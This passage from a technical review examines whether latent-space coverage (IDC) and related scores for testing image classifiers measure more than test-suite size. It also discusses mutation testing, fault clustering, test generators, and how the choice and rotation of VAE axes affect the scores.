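Size doesn't explain the mutation scores so easily. Humbatova and colleagues reduced the MNIST test set from 10,000 images to the 4,813 that the network classified most confidently. Although the reduced set was still about half the size of the original, its mutation score fell from 100% to 12%. The mutation score can therefore drop sharply when a test set is weak, but it dropped here because the set lost difficult images. Slanted digits of either kind presumably include plenty of those.

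A stable mutation score isn't necessarily a defect. The left-slanting digits detected every alteration that the full set did, so the right-slanting digits weren't needed to find these particular mistakes. Mistakes such as stopping training early probably harm a network's performance on digits of every slant, and almost any varied sample would reveal them.

Mutation testing is itself an uncertain measure of a test suite. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, note that it assumes artificial faults behave like real ones, which is largely unverified for deep learning. DeepCrime is also no longer the most sensitive tool. *MuFF* (2025) reports a method that generates mutants 61 times faster, with sensitivity 25 percentage points higher. The speed matters because Dola and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of this comparison to avoid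 training thousands of networks.

They also suggest a kind of mutant that would make the comparison more informative, a network trained without any images that have a certain combination of features, such as left-slanting digits with thick strokes. Only a test suite that contained the missing combination could be expected to reveal the fault. If IDC fell whenever a suite lost the ability to detect such networks, and fell less when the suite lost the same number of other images, that would be good evidence that the score registers features that matter for testing.

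## Does higher coverage mean that a test suite finds more faults?

A tester can compute IDC before anyone has labelled the test images. If suites with higher coverage reliably found more faults, the tester could use the score to decide which suite is worth labelling. In 2023, Dola and colleagues tested whether they do and found an almost perfect correlation between coverage and the number of faults, but the design of their experiment made a high correlation nearly inevitable.

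### Suites that only grow

They used the test images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four VAEs and three networks for each dataset. They took one latent dimension at a time and divided it into 20 intervals. The first suite contained every test image in the first interval. The second suite added the images in the second interval, and so on, until the twentieth suite contained the whole test set. For each suite, they computed 3-way coverage and counted the images that each network mispredicted.

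They compared the two sequences with Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the values. For $n$ suites it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a suite's rank by coverage and its rank by mispredictions. The results lay between 0.99 and 1 for every network and VAE. A repeat on ImageNet, with the photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels for the VAE, gave a correlation of 1.

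Each suite contains the one before it, so neither coverage nor the number of mispredictions can fall as the suites grow. If both rise at every step, every $d_i$ is zero and the correlation is exactly 1, whatever the two quantities measure. Replacing coverage with the number of images in the suite, or with their total file size, would give the same correlation.

The correlation could drop below 1 only if one of the counts did not increase at some step, which was unlikely. LeNet-5 mispredicted 1.47% of the MNIST test images, so a random batch of 500 images, the average size of one step, would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of containing no misprediction. On CIFAR-10, where the networks mispredicted more than 16% of the images, the chance is practically zero.

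One dimension of a Fashion-MNIST VAE shows the effect of size directly. It is close to the cut-off for noise dimensions and has very few images in its first eight intervals. Coverage and mispredictions both stayed low over those intervals and then jumped, because both follow the number of images.

The experiment shows that mispredicted images occur all along the latent dimensions. Dola and colleagues argue that IDC identifies faults effectively when they are spread across the data distribution. But if failures were spread perfectly evenly, a random sample of the same size would find just as many as a high-coverage test suite. Higher coverage can help find more faults only if some failures occur in combinations of features that a random sample tends to miss.

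### How much size alone explains

If the latent values follow the VAE's prior exactly, each random test has a 1 in 8,000 chance of covering a given 3-way combination. By the formula given earlier for 20 intervals, $N$ random tests then cover an average share of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{8000}\right)^N$$

The chance of finding a fault has the same form. Suppose a fault makes a network mispredict a share $p$ of all images. The probability that $N$ random tests include at least one of these images is

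$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If $p$ is close to 1/8000, the two curves almost coincide. Real values can be that close. In one study, a LeNet-5 network classified 96% of its 60,000 MNIST training images correctly, which leaves about 2,400 mispredictions. The researchers sorted mispredictions into 307 groups and treated each group as one fault. On average, each fault therefore accounts for about 8 images, or 1 in 7,500 of the training images. The table assumes that all the groups are equally large.

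| Random tests | Expected 3-way coverage | Expected share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 46% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 93% |

Nothing in this calculation links the covered features to the faults. The two columns rise together because both depend on the number of tests.

Under the same ideal conditions, nearly all the variation in IDC among random suites of mixed sizes would come from size. The IDC of random suites of 1,000 tests would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.1 percentage points, whereas adding another 1,000 tests would raise IDC by about 10 points.

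### Predicting how many faults a suite will find

In *TEASMA* (2023, revised 2024), Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues aimed to use coverage to predict how many faults an unlabelled test set would reveal, so that a tester could decide whether the set was worth labelling.

They counted faults instead of mispredictions, because one underlying problem can cause many mispredictions. A suite with 50 versions of the same mistake tells a developer less than one with 50 different mistakes. For this they used a clustering method by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. The method describes each mispredicted image by features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and groups similar images. Each cluster stands for one fault, and a suite detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster:

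$$\text{fault detection rate} = \frac{\text{number of clusters with an image in the suite}}{\text{number of clusters}}$$

The study covered eight network-dataset pairs, from LeNet-5 on MNIST to InceptionV3 on ImageNet. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues drew random subsets of each training set, 300 of each size, and adjusted the sizes until the fault detection rates ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. For every subset, they computed IDC, a mutation score, and both likelihood-based and distance-based surprise coverage. They left out IDC's OOD filter because all the images came from the original datasets.

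IDC and both kinds of surprise coverage had rank correlations of 0.99 or more with the fault detection rate in all eight pairings. These subsets were not nested, so the study does not have that flaw. But their sizes varied widely, and size alone could produce correlations this high.

The mutation results support this reading. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues made mutants by directly altering copies of the trained networks, for example by shuffling a neuron's weights, and calculated the mutation score in three ways. To show how the first two ways differ, they give an example with two mutants and a test set of four digits, labelled 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant mispredicts the first two digits, and the other mispredicts all four.

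| Way of calculating the score | Score in the example | Correlation with fault detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutants that at least one test detects | 2/2 = 1 | 0.45 to 0.92 |
| Share of mutant-and-class pairs that at least one test detects | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Average share of mutants that each test detects | 0.75 | below 0.1 |

The first score soon reaches its maximum, because one image is enough to detect a mutant. The second counts up to ten classes for every mutant, so it keeps rising for longer. The third is an average, which does not tend to grow with the suite, and its correlation with faults disappears. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that an average does not indicate how well a whole suite can detect faults. One would also expect this pattern if the high correlations came mainly from suite size.

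#### From the training set to the test set

For each network and score, the researchers next fitted a curve to the training subsets, choosing among several shapes, and used it to predict the fault detection rates of random subsets of the test set. The table gives root mean square errors, so 0.18 means that predictions were typically off by about 18 percentage points. The last column gives the factor by which actual rates tended to exceed the predicted ones.

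| Score | Error on training subsets | Average error on test subsets | Actual rate relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.95 to 1.23 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.81 to 1.67 |
| IDC | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.10 to 1.62 |

Likelihood-based surprise coverage did so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. For two networks, the actual rates were about eight times the predicted rates, even though this score had also correlated with faults at 0.99 or more. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a score predicts the number of faults well.

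IDC had the smallest errors on the training subsets and the largest average error of the three on the test subsets. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suggest that this is because IDC ignores the network under test. An image that the network classifies correctly still raises IDC, although it reveals no fault. Networks usually misclassify a larger share of test images than of training images, so the same coverage corresponds to more faults on the test set.

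This explanation doesn't fit all of their results. LeNet-5 was 96% accurate on both the training and the test images of MNIST, yet the actual rates were 1.45 times the predicted ones. On SVHN, the accuracy of LeNet-5 fell from 94% to 87%, but the factor was only 1.10, the lowest of the eight.

A change in how they counted faults may matter more. They counted every cluster on the training set, but on the test set they counted only the clusters to which they had assigned at least one test image. By definition, the full MNIST test set detects 100% of the faults, although Dola and colleagues measured its coverage at only 59%. A training subset of the same size would have similar coverage, but by the rough calculation above it would find only about 74% of the faults. A curve fitted to the training data would therefore predict 74% for the full test set, and the actual rate would be 1.36 times the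 prediction. For LeNet-5 on SVHN, which has 26,032 test images, the same reasoning gives a factor of 1.08. Both factors are close to the observed values of 1.45 and 1.10.

The new count also affects the other scores, but those depend on how the network responds and may rise faster on images it has not seen. That would raise the predictions and cancel part of the error.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues recommend the mutation score for critical systems and IDC where speed matters, since the mutation score took about eight times as long. Their comparison omits a simpler predictor, the number of tests. A tester knows this number without training a VAE, so IDC is useful for prediction only to the extent that it predicts faults better than the number of tests does. The existing data include 300 subsets of each size, so one could check this by calculating the correlation between IDC and faults separately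 within each size.

### Suites of equal size

Aghababaeyan and colleagues held suite size fixed, though not for IDC. They used six network-dataset pairs and five suite sizes between 100 and 1,000, for 30 configurations in total. For each configuration, they drew 60 random suites and correlated several scores with the number of faults, counted with the clustering method later used in *TEASMA*.

| Score | Configurations with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
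|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

At the 5% level used here, chance would produce about one significant positive result in 30, so two or three are hardly more than chance would give. In *TEASMA*, where suite sizes varied, both kinds of surprise coverage correlated almost perfectly with faults. Here, with suites of equal size, one kind had significant positive correlations in three configurations and the other in none. Harel-Canada and colleagues, who also kept the number of images fixed, found little support for neuron coverage.

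Size may not explain the whole contrast, because the two designs also differ in other ways. For example, *TEASMA* drew its subsets from the training data. A fixed-size comparison can also miss a real effect. With 60 suites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, and random suites of equal size may have very similar coverage, which makes a correlation harder to detect. A suite chosen for its high coverage might still find more faults than a random one.

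#### Why diversity did better

Geometric diversity measures how different the images in a suite are from one another. VGG-16 turns each image into a vector of features, and the score is the squared volume of the box that these vectors span:

$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^{\mathsf{T}})$$

Each row of $V_S$ holds the features of one image in the suite $S$. Two images with the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a score of 1. If the second vector is (0.9, 0.1) instead, the box is almost flat and the score drops to 0.01.

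Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked that geometric diversity changes with a suite's content when its size is constant. They took suites of 100 images and replaced some images with others from new classes, increasing the number of classes from one to ten. Geometric diversity rose at each step.

The 30 out of 30 result calls for some caution because the diversity score and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features. A suite that is widely spread in this feature space may land in more fault clusters for that reason alone. The researchers also clustered all the test images, including correctly classified ones, and found that suites covering more of these general clusters did not detect significantly more faults. Spread alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the shared features may still favor the diversity score. IDC would not have this advantage because its features come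 from a VAE.

The result also depends on what counts as a fault. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with misprediction rates, so the evidence for diversity depends on the clusters being real faults. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a cluster, all of which the networks had originally mispredicted, and tested them on the rest. On average over the ten largest clusters, the retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly. The first network averaged only 28% on other clusters. The clusters do seem to correspond to partly separate problems.

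Geometric diversity can't entirely replace a coverage criterion. It has no maximum that a tester could use to decide when to stop, and it doesn't identify which combinations are missing. It is also zero if a suite contains two images with identical features or has more images than features.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues left latent-space coverage out of their comparison because of results that Byun and colleagues had published earlier.

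### Selecting tests by latent-space coverage

Those results come from the 2021 study of manifold combination coverage, which requires a test in every cell of the latent space. Byun and colleagues simulated a tester who has a large pool of unlabelled images but can label only some of them. For MNIST, the pool held 90,500 images, drawn from EMNIST and a set of corrupted digits. The CIFAR-10 pool was similar. The third pool had 55,262 dashboard images from Udacity, a driving dataset on which networks predict the steering angle.

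They went through each pool in a random order and kept an image only if it raised the coverage score, up to a fixed number of tests. They did this separately for each criterion and then measured how many of the selected images made the network fail. They also tried sorting the pool first, starting with the images the network was least certain about. The table gives the range over three networks per dataset. The latent-space column is for the version with six intervals in each of seven dimensions.

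| Dataset | Random selection | Latent-space coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.0% to 11.5% | 7.1% to 7.7% | 20.7% to 26.6% | 31.0% to 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2% to 11.4% | 11.2% to 11.6% | 10.9% to 17.8% | 24.5% to 43.3% |
| Udacity | 16.0% to 17.4% | 40.0% to 65.0% | not measured | 55.7% to 78.3% |

The CIFAR-10 range for random selection omits one published value, 1.1%, which looks like a misprint for about 11%. The surprise coverage column shows the coarser of two versions.

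Latent-space coverage was worse than random selection at finding faults on MNIST, about the same on CIFAR-10 and much better on Udacity. The selection rule, which discards an image only when an earlier image has already filled the same cell, helps to explain why. On MNIST, failing images made up a smaller share of the selected suite than of the pool, so they must have landed in filled cells more often than the other images did. The failures were bunched together, and the rule discarded many as repeats. On Udacity, the images the network handled well tended to repeat instead.

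Selecting by coverage therefore finds more failures when failures are more varied than successes, and fewer when they are less varied. Udacity may be a favourable case because its pool came from different driving conditions than the training data and had a different mix of steering angles. Byun and colleagues scored how closely the steering angles in each suite matched those in the training data, where 1 is a perfect match. Random suites scored 0.64, and suites chosen by latent-space coverage scored 0.76 to 0.81.

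Latent-space coverage is unlikely to owe its MNIST result to running out of new cells before it reached the maximum number of tests. Running out would lower a criterion's score if, as appears to be the case, the published percentages are shares of that maximum and not of the tests actually selected. But the version with five intervals had less than a third as many cells as the version with six, and it found almost exactly the same share of failures on MNIST. Running out would explain why neuron coverage, which is easy to satisfy with few images, scored below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

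Throwing away repeated failures may even be desirable, because a suite with fewer failures could reveal more distinct faults. Byun and colleagues did not count faults, but they checked indirectly by adding 1,000 selected images to the training data and retraining the networks. Neither selection method was clearly better on MNIST, where accuracy after retraining ranged from 98.4% to 99.4% with random selection and from 98.7% to 99.1% with latent-space coverage.

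Sorting the images to put the most uncertain first had a much larger effect than any coverage criterion. Combining sorting with a coverage criterion usually did worse than sorting alone. For LeNet on MNIST, the share of failures fell from 41.0% with sorting alone to 27.2% when the latent-space coverage rule also applied. However, sorting requires running the network on the whole pool, and it doesn't measure how thorough the final suite is.

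This is the only one of these experiments that separates the effect of latent-space coverage from that of suite size, but it used the older criterion, which counts full combinations rather than the triples that IDC counts. Byun and colleagues also used only one random order for each pool, so we don't know how much the percentages would vary by chance. A similar test of IDC would compare suites of equal size, some built to have high 3-way coverage and others low, and count the distinct faults each suite finds.

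### Full coverage and rare inputs

CIT4DNN builds test suites to have full t-way coverage, so one can measure how many faults such a suite reveals. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (2024), Dola, McDaniel and colleagues compared it with SINVAD, an earlier generator that also searches the latent space of a VAE. CIT4DNN reached 9 times the coverage, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster.

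The lead in coverage over SINVAD is no surprise, because SINVAD doesn't aim for t-way coverage. The lead in faults doesn't show that higher coverage was the cause, because the two generators also search differently, and the ratios alone don't separate the effect of coverage from that of the number of tests.

Random sampling from the prior, with the same number of tests, would be a more demanding baseline. By the formula above, 14,658 random points, the size of CIT4DNN's 3-way suite for MNIST, would cover about 84% of the triples. For SVHN, 29,702 random points would cover about 98%. The systematic method can therefore improve on random sampling only by covering the combinations that random sampling misses, so its value for finding faults depends on whether those combinations are unusually likely to cause failures.

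#### Aiming at the rare region

The second purpose of CIT4DNN is to generate inputs that are rare in the training data. As an example of the danger such inputs pose, Dola and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky.

Rarity here is defined by distance in the latent space. IDC's target density shell holds the most typical part of the distribution, such as 99.99% of the probability. CIT4DNN can instead use the thin region between that shell and a slightly larger one, for example one that holds 99.9999%. Only about one random point in 10,000 falls into this region, so a tester sampling at random would need about 100 million points to get 10,000 rare ones. CIT4DNN instead builds the region's limits into its search for combinations, and if a point it draws still falls outside, it moves the point back in.

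For rare inputs, CIT4DNN had 107 times the coverage of SINVAD and found 111 times as many faults. Compared with random sampling, it achieved higher coverage with about a millionth as many tests and ran 56 times faster. These are large gains for anyone who wants rare images. But the two SINVAD ratios are nearly equal, as they would be if SINVAD produced very few rare images and so had little coverage and few faults in that region. Comparing the number of faults per test for rare and common inputs would show whether rare inputs are more likely to expose faults.

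Faults found in the rare region are also less certain to be real. CIT4DNN counts a fault whenever two networks disagree about an image. Latent vectors far from the centre may decode into strange or unreadable images, and networks can easily disagree about an image that has no correct label. A higher fault count could therefore partly reflect a higher share of invalid images.

#### A generator that ignores coverage

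*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), co-written by Matthew Dwyer of the IDC and CIT4DNN teams, compares CIT4DNN with a generator called LATTE. LATTE starts from a real image and moves its latent code part of the way towards that of an image from another class. It isn't designed to cover the latent space. On five datasets and ten networks, with matched testing budgets, LATTE exposed more faults than CIT4DNN and two other latent-space generators, SINVAD and Mimicry, and the failures it found were more diverse.

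This agrees with the 2021 result for sorting by uncertainty. Both methods look for images near the border between classes, where a network is most likely to change its answer, and both found more failures than methods based on coverage. But LATTE counts a fault when a network's prediction differs from its prediction for the original image, or when two networks disagree. An image halfway between an 8 and a 9 may have no right answer, and the paper doesn't treat a changed prediction as a definite error.

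## How much does the score depend on the model that defines the features?

Two testers who train different VAEs on the same data will get different IDC scores for the same tests. The VAEs may differ in how many usable dimensions they have, how they spread the images along those dimensions, or how they divide the visible features among them. In 2023, Dola and colleagues measured part of this effect by scoring the same test suites with four VAEs per dataset.

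### Four VAEs on the same tests

For each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers trained two β-TCVAEs of different sizes, one FactorVAE and one Two-Stage VAE. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE penalise statistical dependence between the latent dimensions to encourage each dimension to encode a separate feature. The Two-Stage VAE trains a second VAE on the latent values of the first, which brings the distribution of the final values closer to the normal prior.

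They started with 1,000 random test images and added 1,000 at a time until the suite contained all 10,000. They did this 20 times. On all three datasets, 3-way coverage was highest with the Two-Stage VAE, lower with FactorVAE and lowest with the two β-TCVAEs. In seven of nine statistical comparisons, every run with one VAE scored higher than every run with the other, which gave a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻¹², the smallest the test can give for two groups of 20.

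These p-values reflect only the random choice of tests, because the researchers trained each VAE once for this experiment. They show that these particular VAEs differ, but two VAEs of the same type might differ as well.

The ranking followed how closely the latent values matched the prior. Dola and colleagues measured this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of points by their average similarity. If $x$ and $x'$ are latent values of images, $y$ and $y'$ are random draws from the prior, and $k$ is a similarity that shrinks with distance, then

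$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If both sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the squared MMD is zero. For example, in one dimension with the similarity $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD is about 0.06 if the latent values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. It is about 0.16 if every latent value is zero, as is nearly the case in a noise dimension.

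The CIFAR-10 results show how much the VAEs differed.

| VAE | Latent dimensions | Usable dimensions | MMD, all dimensions | MMD, usable dimensions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, smaller | 32 | 11 | 0.353 | 0.126 | among the two lowest |
| β-TCVAE, larger | 64 | 11 | 0.452 | 0.136 | among the two lowest |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 25 | 0.120 | 0.087 | second highest |
| Two-Stage VAE | 64 | 63 | 0.016 | 0.016 | highest |

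The VAEs with lower MMD also had more usable dimensions, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Closeness to the prior is more likely to have caused the higher scores. By the formula given earlier, expected coverage doesn't depend on the number of dimensions when the latent values follow the prior exactly. When they don't, some combinations are more common than others, so more tests repeat combinations already covered and coverage falls. The MMD values are only roughly comparable, since distances between points tend to grow with the number of dimensions.

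The same formula shows how much a better VAE could raise the score. For 10,000 random tests and 20 intervals, it gives a maximum of 71%, which the tests reach only if all combinations are equally common. With the smaller β-TCVAEs, the full test sets scored 59% on MNIST and 57% on Fashion-MNIST, so another VAE could raise these scores by up to about 12 and 14 points without any change to the tests.

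### Is the VAE with the higher score better?

Dola and colleagues recommend VAEs with a low MMD because they make IDC more sensitive. A low MMD means that the intervals fill evenly, which IDC needs, but it doesn't indicate what the intervals represent. For the same reason, a high score on random tests is weak evidence that a VAE has learned useful features. If a tester replaced the encoder with a function that gives each image an arbitrary fixed point drawn from the prior, the MMD would be close to zero and the expected coverage would be the full 71%, although the points would have nothing to do with what the images show.

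The researchers also recommend VAEs trained to separate the features. These two recommendations conflict in their results. The β-TCVAEs, which they describe as designed to produce weakly correlated dimensions, had the highest MMD on every dataset, and the Two-Stage VAE, which is designed to match the prior, had the lowest.

A tester mainly needs the ranking of two test suites to stay the same across VAEs. The four-VAE experiment can't show whether it does, because each suite contained the one before it, so the larger suite had to score at least as high with every VAE. The dSprites experiment described earlier is more informative, because new feature values raised coverage significantly more than extra familiar images did with all three VAE designs (all p < 10⁻¹⁶). At least on simple images with five usable dimensions, this broad result did not depend on a particular VAE.

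### Coverage changes when the axes rotate

Two VAEs that match the prior equally well can still give the same tests different scores. The standard normal prior is the same in every direction, so rotating the latent space leaves it unchanged. The rotation does change coverage, because IDC divides the space along its axes.

The smallest example has two latent dimensions, each cut at zero, so there are four possible sign combinations. The first column of the table gives the latent values of four test images, and the third column gives those values after a 45-degree rotation.

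| Original position | Signs | Rotated position | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | +, + | (0.57, 0.85) | +, + |
| (1, −0.2) | +, − | (0.85, 0.57) | +, + |
| (−1, 0.2) | −, + | (−0.85, −0.57) | −, − |
| (−1, −0.2) | −, − | (−0.57, −0.85) | −, − |

The tests cover all four combinations before the rotation but only two afterwards, so the 2-way score falls from 100% to 50%. The rotation doesn't change the images, their distances from one another, or the probability of each one under the prior. If the decoder reverses the rotation before it produces an image, it also generates exactly the same images. MMD can't reveal the difference either, as long as its similarity measure depends only on distance.

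This problem hardly affects large random suites, because a random suite has the same expected coverage along any set of axes if the latent values follow the prior. It matters for suites that concentrate on some features and neglect others, which are the suites a coverage criterion should identify.

A representation is disentangled if each of its dimensions responds to only one of the features that generated the data. If stroke thickness and slant each had their own latent dimension, the original axes in the example would be disentangled and the rotated ones would mix the two features. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't determine which axes are disentangled.

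Their theorem applies to any latent space with two or more independent dimensions. Every such space has infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every dimension of $f(z)$ depends on every dimension of $z$. The 45-degree rotation is one such function for the normal distribution. The theorem also covers distributions that rotation would change, such as a uniform distribution over a square. A model with one feature per dimension and a model that mixes all the features can therefore produce the same distribution of images, so a learning method that uses only the images cannot distinguish them.

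The proof covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models, so some structure in real images and some tendency of VAE training could still together lead to the right axes. Locatello and colleagues themselves point this out and argue that researchers should state which assumptions they rely on.

### How VAE training favours certain axes

VAE training tends to favor particular orientations of the latent space. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this tendency to a simplification in the encoder. For each image, the encoder returns a separate spread for each latent dimension and no correlations between dimensions. Developers chose this form, called a diagonal posterior, mainly because it makes the computation easier. Without this restriction, rotating the latent space would leave the training objective unchanged.

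During training, the decoder receives the encoder's mean plus random noise of the stated spread. Noise makes the reconstruction worse, but the penalty term raises the loss when noise is low. The total loss is lowest when dimensions that strongly affect the image get little noise and the others get more. This works best when the dimensions differ greatly in their influence.

An example by Rolínek and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Suppose a decoder turns two latent values $x$ and $y$ into three pixels, $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. If the noise in the two dimensions has standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the expected squared error it adds is

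$$50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2$$

The penalty roughly fixes the product of $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$. After a 45-degree rotation, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error more than doubles to 52.4, although both decoders can produce exactly the same images. The best axes, which give an error of 23.2, are a few degrees from the original ones, where the two dimensions have perpendicular effects on the pixels.

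Training therefore pushes the axes towards perpendicular directions with unequal influence on the pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, chooses its axes in a similar way.

This reduces the rotation problem but doesn't fully align the axes. Rolínek and colleagues measured how far trained decoders were from perfect alignment, which scores 0. They didn't compute β-VAE values for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because choosing the β-VAE's settings would have required known features.

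| Model | dSprites | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (a VAE with a reweighted penalty) | 0.76 | not measured | not measured |
| Ordinary VAE | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| β-VAE without the diagonal restriction | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.02 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

The models with diagonal posteriors were the best aligned on every dataset, which supports the explanation. But on MNIST, the ordinary VAE was only about a quarter of the way from a random decoder to perfect alignment. The measure also covers the decoder only near one image at a time. A dimension could line up with slant near one digit and with something else near another, so the same interval could correspond to different features in different parts of the latent space.

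*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) proves that a linear VAE with diagonal posteriors recovers the true independent factors of suitable linear data, except for their order and signs. That would be enough for IDC, because it uses the same symmetrical intervals in every dimension, so reordering dimensions or reversing their signs doesn't change the score.

The linear result requires every factor to have a different strength. If two perpendicular factors affect the pixels equally, every rotation of them gives the same error, so training does not favor any one of them. For example, moving a small square sideways or upwards changes the picture by about the same amount, so an axis for diagonal movement may give an equally low error.

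For ordinary, nonlinear decoders, Allen proves a similar result under two conditions on how the decoder responds to small changes in the latent values. Diagonal posteriors encourage these conditions only on average over the region around each image, which may explain why VAEs separate features unreliably. The result also requires the process that generated the data to satisfy the same conditions, which nobody can check for photographs without knowing their true features. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) adds that the diagonal posterior is not sufficient by itself, and attributes the separation of features to the posterior acting together with the prior's independent dimensions.

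### How reliable are the axes in practice?

The axes a VAE tends to learn match human features only when those features happen to vary the pixels in the right pattern. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how fragile this match is. They trained a network to alter every image in a dataset slightly, leaving the underlying features intact but giving a VAE a lower loss if its axes mixed those features than if it separated them. They then trained VAEs on the altered images and, for comparison, on images with random noise of the same maximum size.

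The table gives the mutual information gap, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when one latent dimension carries much more information about a feature than any other. Each value is an average over ten training runs. Shapes3D is a second dataset with known features.

| VAE | dSprites: original | altered | noisy | Shapes3D: original | altered | noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
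| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

On Shapes3D, the targeted changes sharply reduced the score, but random noise did not. The evidence from dSprites is weaker because noise also lowered the scores, and for FactorVAE it lowered them more than the targeted changes did. IDC used two of these three types, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world images have the convenient structure that makes the axes match in the original datasets.

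Chance also plays a large part. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six training methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on seven datasets. The training method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good settings because they had a luckier starting point.

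A tester who trains many VAEs would need the true features to know which one is best. Locatello and colleagues found no clear pattern linking scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, to how well a model separates the features. Settings chosen on one dataset were also of little use on another. They did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59% of trials when the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, and in 55% when the measure changed as well as the dataset.

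Another result directly affects IDC, which uses the encoder's mean as an image's position. Most of the methods made random samples from the encoder's output uncorrelated across dimensions, but the means remained correlated, and a stronger penalty generally increased the correlation. The exception, which IDC did not use, was a method that acts directly on the means.

Correlated dimensions make some combinations rare. If two normally distributed dimensions have a correlation of 0.5, each combination of opposite signs contains a sixth of the images, compared with a quarter if they were uncorrelated. With 20 intervals per dimension, a very high value in one and a very low value in the other would occur together much more rarely still. That combination would appear as a gap in IDC because of the axes the encoder happened to learn.

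### Does IDC need one feature per dimension?

Dola and colleagues accept that a VAE may combine several features in one dimension or spread one feature over several. They argue that IDC still works because its intervals cover the whole latent space and every feature must be somewhere in it.

The argument holds for full combinations, which fix an interval in every dimension, but IDC counts only triples. Suppose thickness and slant are each spread over two dimensions, as in the rotated example. Specifying a particular thickness then requires a 2-way combination of latent values, and specifying three features, each spread over its own pair of dimensions, would require a 6-way combination. A suite could therefore cover every triple of intervals and still miss a combination of three feature values.

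The dSprites results suggest that the score still has some use when the axes are mixed. Removing all the large shapes from a suite empties a region of the latent space, so some triples will probably disappear whatever the axes are. A missing interaction leaves a smaller gap that is easier to overlook. For example, a suite might include hearts and left-hand shapes but no hearts on the left.

Testers could measure how much the axes matter without training anything. They would encode two suites of equal size, apply the same random rotation to both, recompute the scores, and repeat this many times. If the higher-scoring suite changed between rotations, the comparison would depend on the axes. Testers could also compare several VAEs trained from different starting points, although this would mix the effect of the axes with differences in what the VAEs had learned.

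### Can a tester tell what is missing?

A coverage report is most useful when the tester can use it to decide what to add. The decoder can illustrate a missing triple, but a triple sets only three dimensions and the decoder requires values for all of them. A single image therefore doesn't show which of its visible properties come from the triple. The tester would have to generate several images with the same triple and see what they share.

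Larger VAEs leave too many gaps for people to review and find out which real situations the tests neglect. With the 63-dimensional CIFAR-10 VAE, 10,000 random tests would leave about 90 million triples uncovered even under ideal conditions. A generator can still fill such gaps automatically.

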